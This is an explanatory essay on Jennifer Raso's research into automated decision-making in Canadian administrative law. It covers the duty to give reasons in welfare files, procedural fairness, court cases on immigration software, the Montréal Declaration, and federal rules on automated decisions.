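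## What does Raso think the law should do about automated decisions?

Raso wants administrative lawyers to focus less on individual decisions after they are made and more on the systems that produce them. She thinks the people who build databases, design forms and train caseworkers should have their own responsibilities. Her proposals concern what lawyers should examine and whom they should involve, rather than the wording of a statute. They grew out of her research on the basic legal duty to give reasons.

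### Reasons in a welfare file

Legal scholars often write as if an official had set out the reasons for a decision in one place. This is accurate enough for many decisions that reach a court. A tribunal, for example, explains its decision in a ruling that anyone can read.

In "Unity in the Eye of the Beholder?" (2020), Raso argues that reasons look unified only at that scale. In an Ontario Works office, a decision may build up over weeks through data entries, emails and notes by several people. Caseworkers use the notes to record evidence, explain decisions and justify outcomes that might be contentious, according to the abstract Daly posted, but they write them for other insiders.

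Raso calls these notes "both more and less than reasons". They are more than reasons because they help an office reach results that the institution will accept, and less because a single note may leave out part of the logic. For example, a caseworker who pays for a client's white shirt might write "shirt for new job, employment expense". A colleague would understand this at once, but the client wouldn't learn that the caseworker had considered another category, or why she rejected it.

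### Being heard by a form

Automation also makes it harder to uphold the duty to hear people. In the slides for a 2019 talk, *Algorithmic Systems and Fair Decision-Making Processes*, Raso starts from *Baker v Canada*, the Supreme Court's leading case on procedural fairness. The court held in 1999 that people affected by a decision should get a full chance to state their case and submit evidence, which the decision-maker must consider.

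Software can keep people from putting their evidence forward, or keep anyone from considering it. Raso has pointed out in her work on interfaces that a form may have no room for the evidence. Or a claimant may upload a long letter from her landlord, but the program calculates her benefit from a drop-down menu before anyone reads it. Raso also asks how people find out that an agency is making a decision about them, and whether they can challenge its basis.

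Raso's chapter "AI and Administrative Law" (2021) argues that Canadian agencies already use algorithmic tools that administrative law doesn't yet account for, and that these tools may undermine fairness, responsibility and justice, as Kent (2021) reports in *Prof. Jennifer Raso publishes chapter on AI and administrative law*. Raso wants policymakers to develop suitable frameworks that respond to the interests of marginalized communities, whom she considers the worst affected.

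Raso's chapter on administrative agencies, published the same year, gives one reason not to leave the problem to the courts. It examines how far the core principles of administrative law are visible in front-line work, where, as Kent explains, judicial review is rare. If almost nobody sues, even excellent judgments will correct few mistakes, so it makes more sense to prevent mistakes when designing the system.

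In their chapter, Raso, Daly and Tomlinson conclude that administrative lawyers will need to engage with the "design, control, and maintenance" of government technology if they want any influence, according to the summary on Administrative Law Matters. They will also have to learn how technologists talk. This is good advice, though much depends on which lawyers take part. A government lawyer at a design meeting acts for the government, while a legal clinic that represents claimants may see different problems in the same form.

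### One refusal, from letter to courtroom

Suppose a woman applying for Ontario Works rents one room in a flat, and a man with a full-time job rents the other. The field for household members wrongly lists him as her spouse, a kind of mistake SAMS sometimes made. The program then adds his wages to her income and finds her ineligible.

She first gets a letter. Ontario Works puts such decisions in a written notice that is supposed to include the reasons, according to Steps to Justice's *Notice of Decision*. Suppose the reason given is that her household's income is too high. This correctly describes the calculation but doesn't mention the flatmate, so she may assume the office misread her bank statement.

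She then asks for a fuller explanation. If the caseworker finds "spouse" in the file, the woman learns which fact to dispute, and a sensible office will correct it quickly. But the file may not show whether a caseworker chose that entry or the software linked two people at one address. A note such as "shares address, confirmed by phone" would fit either possibility.

If the office won't change its decision, the woman can try to have a judge review it, though the judge would normally expect her to use any internal review or appeal first. The judge would look closely at the office's reasoning. In *Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court affirmed that a decision's legitimacy depends on its reasoning as well as its outcome, as a commentary in Law360 explains. If the file contains no evidence of a relationship, or nobody answered her objection, she has a strong case.

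However, the judge works mainly from the material the decision-maker had. This might include the caseworker's notes, but it is unlikely to include the rule that linked the two flatmates or a count of other people with the same problem, so even if the woman wins, someone else who shares a flat can still get the same letter.

### Can existing law absorb automation?

Cary Coglianese, an American scholar of administrative law, is much more confident in existing law. He argues in *Law and Empathy in the Automated State* that most of its principles can accommodate automation, at least when agencies adopt it responsibly.

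The argument uses an analogy to a thermometer. An official who penalizes a food company for storing perishable food at too high a temperature has to show that the thermometer gives accurate readings, but doesn't have to explain how it works. An agency could treat an algorithm in much the same way. It would disclose the algorithm's type and objective, describe in general terms how it processes data, and show that the results are at least as good as those of the current process. American courts already defer to agencies on technical questions, but agencies must still show that they considered the main design options and tested the system.

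Coglianese also sees automation as a way to achieve the traditional aims of administrative law, much of which exists to control officials who might be lazy, biased or corrupt. A program has no personal relationships that could influence its decisions, and its designers have to specify its objective precisely, which could push legislatures to write clearer statutes.

The thermometer is a poor model for the case of the woman and her flatmate, because whether two people are spouses is a legal judgement about their lives, which no instrument can measure. Even if the software classified 99% of households correctly, that would not justify its decision to a person in the other 1%. Coglianese is also writing about American law. After *Vavilov*, a Canadian court would probably want reasons that deal with the woman's situation, which a general description of the software would not provide.

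But the comparison with human officials is harder for Raso to answer. Coglianese and Lai, in *Assessing Automated Administration*, start from the fact that officials also make errors, both alone and in groups. Raso's own research supports their case. Ontario's caseworkers did not fully explain their thinking to clients, and their notes were hard for an outsider to follow, so software did not replace a system of clear reasons. A well-designed program could record every entry, who made it and which rule it triggered, which would give the woman a better explanation than she could piece together from the notes.

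Whether she gets one depends on what the designers choose to record and what the agency agrees to disclose. The two scholars are fairly close on this point. Coglianese even worries that an automated state will lack empathy, and wants people to keep the chance to talk to a human being and have their difficulties acknowledged. That concern is close to Raso's question about how an algorithmic system "hears" anyone. They differ more over whom to trust. Coglianese relies largely on agencies to test their own systems, with courts as a fairly deferential check, while Raso wants outsiders involved before the system exists.

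Canadian law also has a rule that addresses one of Raso's main worries. Officials who have discretion must not fetter it by treating a policy as binding when the statute leaves them a choice. McCann, in *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State*, argues that an algorithm has no discretion but can fetter the discretion that the legislature expects people to exercise. Suppose a law required only "reasonable efforts" to find work, but a program rejected everyone with fewer than ten job applications. A claimant could raise this established objection, but only if she found out that the program used that threshold.

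That difficulty recurs in the Canadian literature. Lang (2021), in *Reviewing algorithmic decision making in administrative law*, warns that AI may deprive people of reasons they are owed, and suggests that lawyers may have to rethink how officials justify decisions. Daly, Raso's co-author, calls his article on AI in administrative tribunals "fairly optimistic" in *New Paper*, but he has reservations about AI in the daily operations of public administration. The distinction is reasonable, because a tribunal usually has two sides who can point out a mistake, whereas a welfare applicant often has to deal with the form alone.

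### Immigration software in court

Immigration is a practical test of these positions because the federal government has automated parts of the work and unsuccessful applicants go to court. In *Haghshenas* (2023), a man who had been refused a work permit objected to the use of Chinook, software that assembles information for visa officers. The Federal Court replied that an officer had made the decision, and that the court's task was to judge whether the decision was reasonable, whether or not artificial intelligence was used. In *When AI Starts Making Administrative Decisions*, the law firm Torkin Manes interprets this as showing a willingness to accept machine learning as a limited component, provided that a human keeps the final authority.

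The court's approach is attractive because an unreasonable refusal is unreasonable no matter who or what prepared the file. But an officer can write sensible reasons about an application that software had already marked as doubtful, and a judge who reads only those reasons will not see how the mark affected the officer.

Tao's master's thesis at the University of British Columbia, *Fair Process* (2025), makes a similar criticism. He argues that the failure to understand how automated immigration decisions are made harms review for both fairness and reasonableness. He proposes writing procedural protections into the immigration statute and developing a procedural code, so that officials get more decisions right the first time. Raso sat on Tao's supervisory committee, so his thesis is not wholly independent support for her views, but it offers a more concrete reform than she does.

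The applicants won an earlier case, *Barre* (2022). A tribunal had taken away two women's refugee status after the government matched their photographs with those of other people. The women suspected that the government had used facial recognition software, but it would not disclose how it had made the match. The Federal Court set the decision aside, partly because the tribunal had allowed this secrecy. In *Responsible AI*, Raso (2024) cites the case as a sign of growing concern about such tools.

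The two cases are compatible. In *Barre*, the photo match was evidence against the women, so the court could apply the ordinary rule that people should be able to answer the evidence against them. In *Haghshenas*, the software, Chinook, organized an officer's work, and the court saw no separate legal problem in that. Most welfare software, like Chinook, arranges what officials see and do, so Raso has reason to doubt that judicial review will reach it.

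### The Montréal Declaration

Alongside government rules for AI, technology companies, consultancies and research institutes publish their own principles for "responsible AI". Raso's article treats these principles as a form of regulation because they are meant to govern how people design and use AI systems. Governments also borrow from them. To study the responsible AI movement, Raso read policy documents, attended events in Montreal and Toronto, and interviewed technologists and ethicists.

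Her main example is the Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence, which a team led mainly by University of Montréal researchers released in December 2018. Its ten principles include privacy, equity and democratic participation. Parts of it resemble administrative law. Under the declaration, when an AI system's decision affects someone's life or reputation, that person should get a justification in accessible language and in the form people would demand from a human decision-maker. Public authorities should also open the code of their decision-making algorithms to everyone unless misuse would be seriously dangerous.

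However, the Declaration is not enforced. A programmer who ignores it does not face the complaint and penalty that a lawyer may face for breaking professional rules. Raso also finds its public consultations hard to assess, because the accessible record does not show exactly who took part or how far they could dissent. The team had no experts from race studies, disability studies or science and technology studies, where scholars have long criticized technology.

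Raso's main objection is that the Declaration relies on two false divisions. One is between artificial and natural intelligence. The preamble describes processing large quantities of information as something natural intelligence used to do alone. Raso replies that people have always needed other people, devices and institutions for such work. This matters in the flatmate case, where the mistake came from the combination of a database link, a rule about household income and an official who accepted the result. Someone looking for a faulty machine or a faulty human might find neither, and so miss how the combination caused the mistake.

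The other division separates the future from the past and present. The Declaration treats harm as a risk to manage while AI develops, but public agencies were already using algorithmic systems, some of which had wrongly denied people benefits or created debts. New systems also learn from old records. If Ontario trained a fraud detection tool on files that contained false household links, the tool could flag people for suspected fraud because of old clerical errors.

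Raso is less convincing when she reads hidden dangers into the Declaration's language. She suggests that its promise of well-being for "all sentient beings" could allow people to be divided into the sentient and the non-sentient, but the phrase is more naturally read as including animals than as excluding people. She also infers from the Declaration's opposition to domination based on "power, wealth, or knowledge" that hierarchies of race or gender appear acceptable. But its equity principle forbids AI systems that reproduce discrimination based on sexual, ethnic and other differences.

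Raso's first of two proposals is to treat an AI system as infrastructure, made up of tools, databases, workers, members of the public and institutions with unequal power over the result. Rules could then require specific actions at specific points in the system, such as building better databases, training front-line workers or auditing the system throughout its life. In the flatmate case, a named team might have to test household links before launch, and a caseworker might have to confirm each one with the applicant.

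The second is to make rule-writing "agonistic", or open to disagreement. Drafters would invite critics as well as friendly experts and use what they know about earlier failures. Raso expects resistance, because she found AI developers hostile to knowledge that challenged their vision of the future.

Inviting critics would probably have improved the Declaration, but it would not have given anyone the power to enforce it. Better participation and a better map of the system also don't give responsible AI the "teeth" that Raso complains it lacks. She suggests that open conflict could strengthen later campaigns for regulation, which is plausible, but someone else would still have to do the enforcing.

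### Canada's rules in 2026

The federal government partly regulates automated systems at the design stage. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire about a system's risks, before it puts the system into production. The result determines which further requirements apply. The department must publish the result, update it when the system changes, and notify people before automated decisions.

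The Directive took effect in April 2019 and aims to keep automated decisions compatible with principles such as legality and procedural fairness, according to GCWiki's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that it covers partial and full automation, and technologies other than AI. This scope fits Raso's broad understanding of the subject. The Government of Canada's *AI Project Support Toolkit* (2026) still tells departments to familiarize themselves with the Directive before they adopt AI.

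However, the Directive applies only to federal departments and to systems they developed or bought after April 2020, so it doesn't cover SAMS, a provincial system from 2014. In Administrative Law Matters' *Accountable Automated Decision-making*, Daly describes it as non-binding "soft law" that relies heavily on the questionnaire. The government expects departments to comply, but a claimant can't rely on the Directive in court as she could on a statute.

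Departments also fill in the questionnaire about their own systems. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* proposes that a senior official sign a report confirming compliance and submit it before the system goes into production. This would assign one part of the responsibility to a named person, much as Raso recommends, but it would not bring in the dissenting outsiders she wants involved.

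Parliament has not filled the gap. The government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in 2022 as part of a larger bill, but it had not become law when an election was called. One aim was to make Canadian rules "interoperable" with those of other countries. In *Interoperable AI Regulation*, an early conference draft, Raso (2025) asks what happens to law when legislators borrow this idea from computing.

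In June 2026 the government released a new AI strategy and a privacy bill within two weeks, as Karadeglija (2026) reported in *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*. Bill C-36 would give people rights against automated decision-making and allow fines of up to $25 million or 5% of a company's global revenue. But it would replace the private-sector privacy law, and few expect it to take effect before about 2030, according to Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026). The bill could therefore cover a bank's automated decisions but not those of an Ontario Works office.
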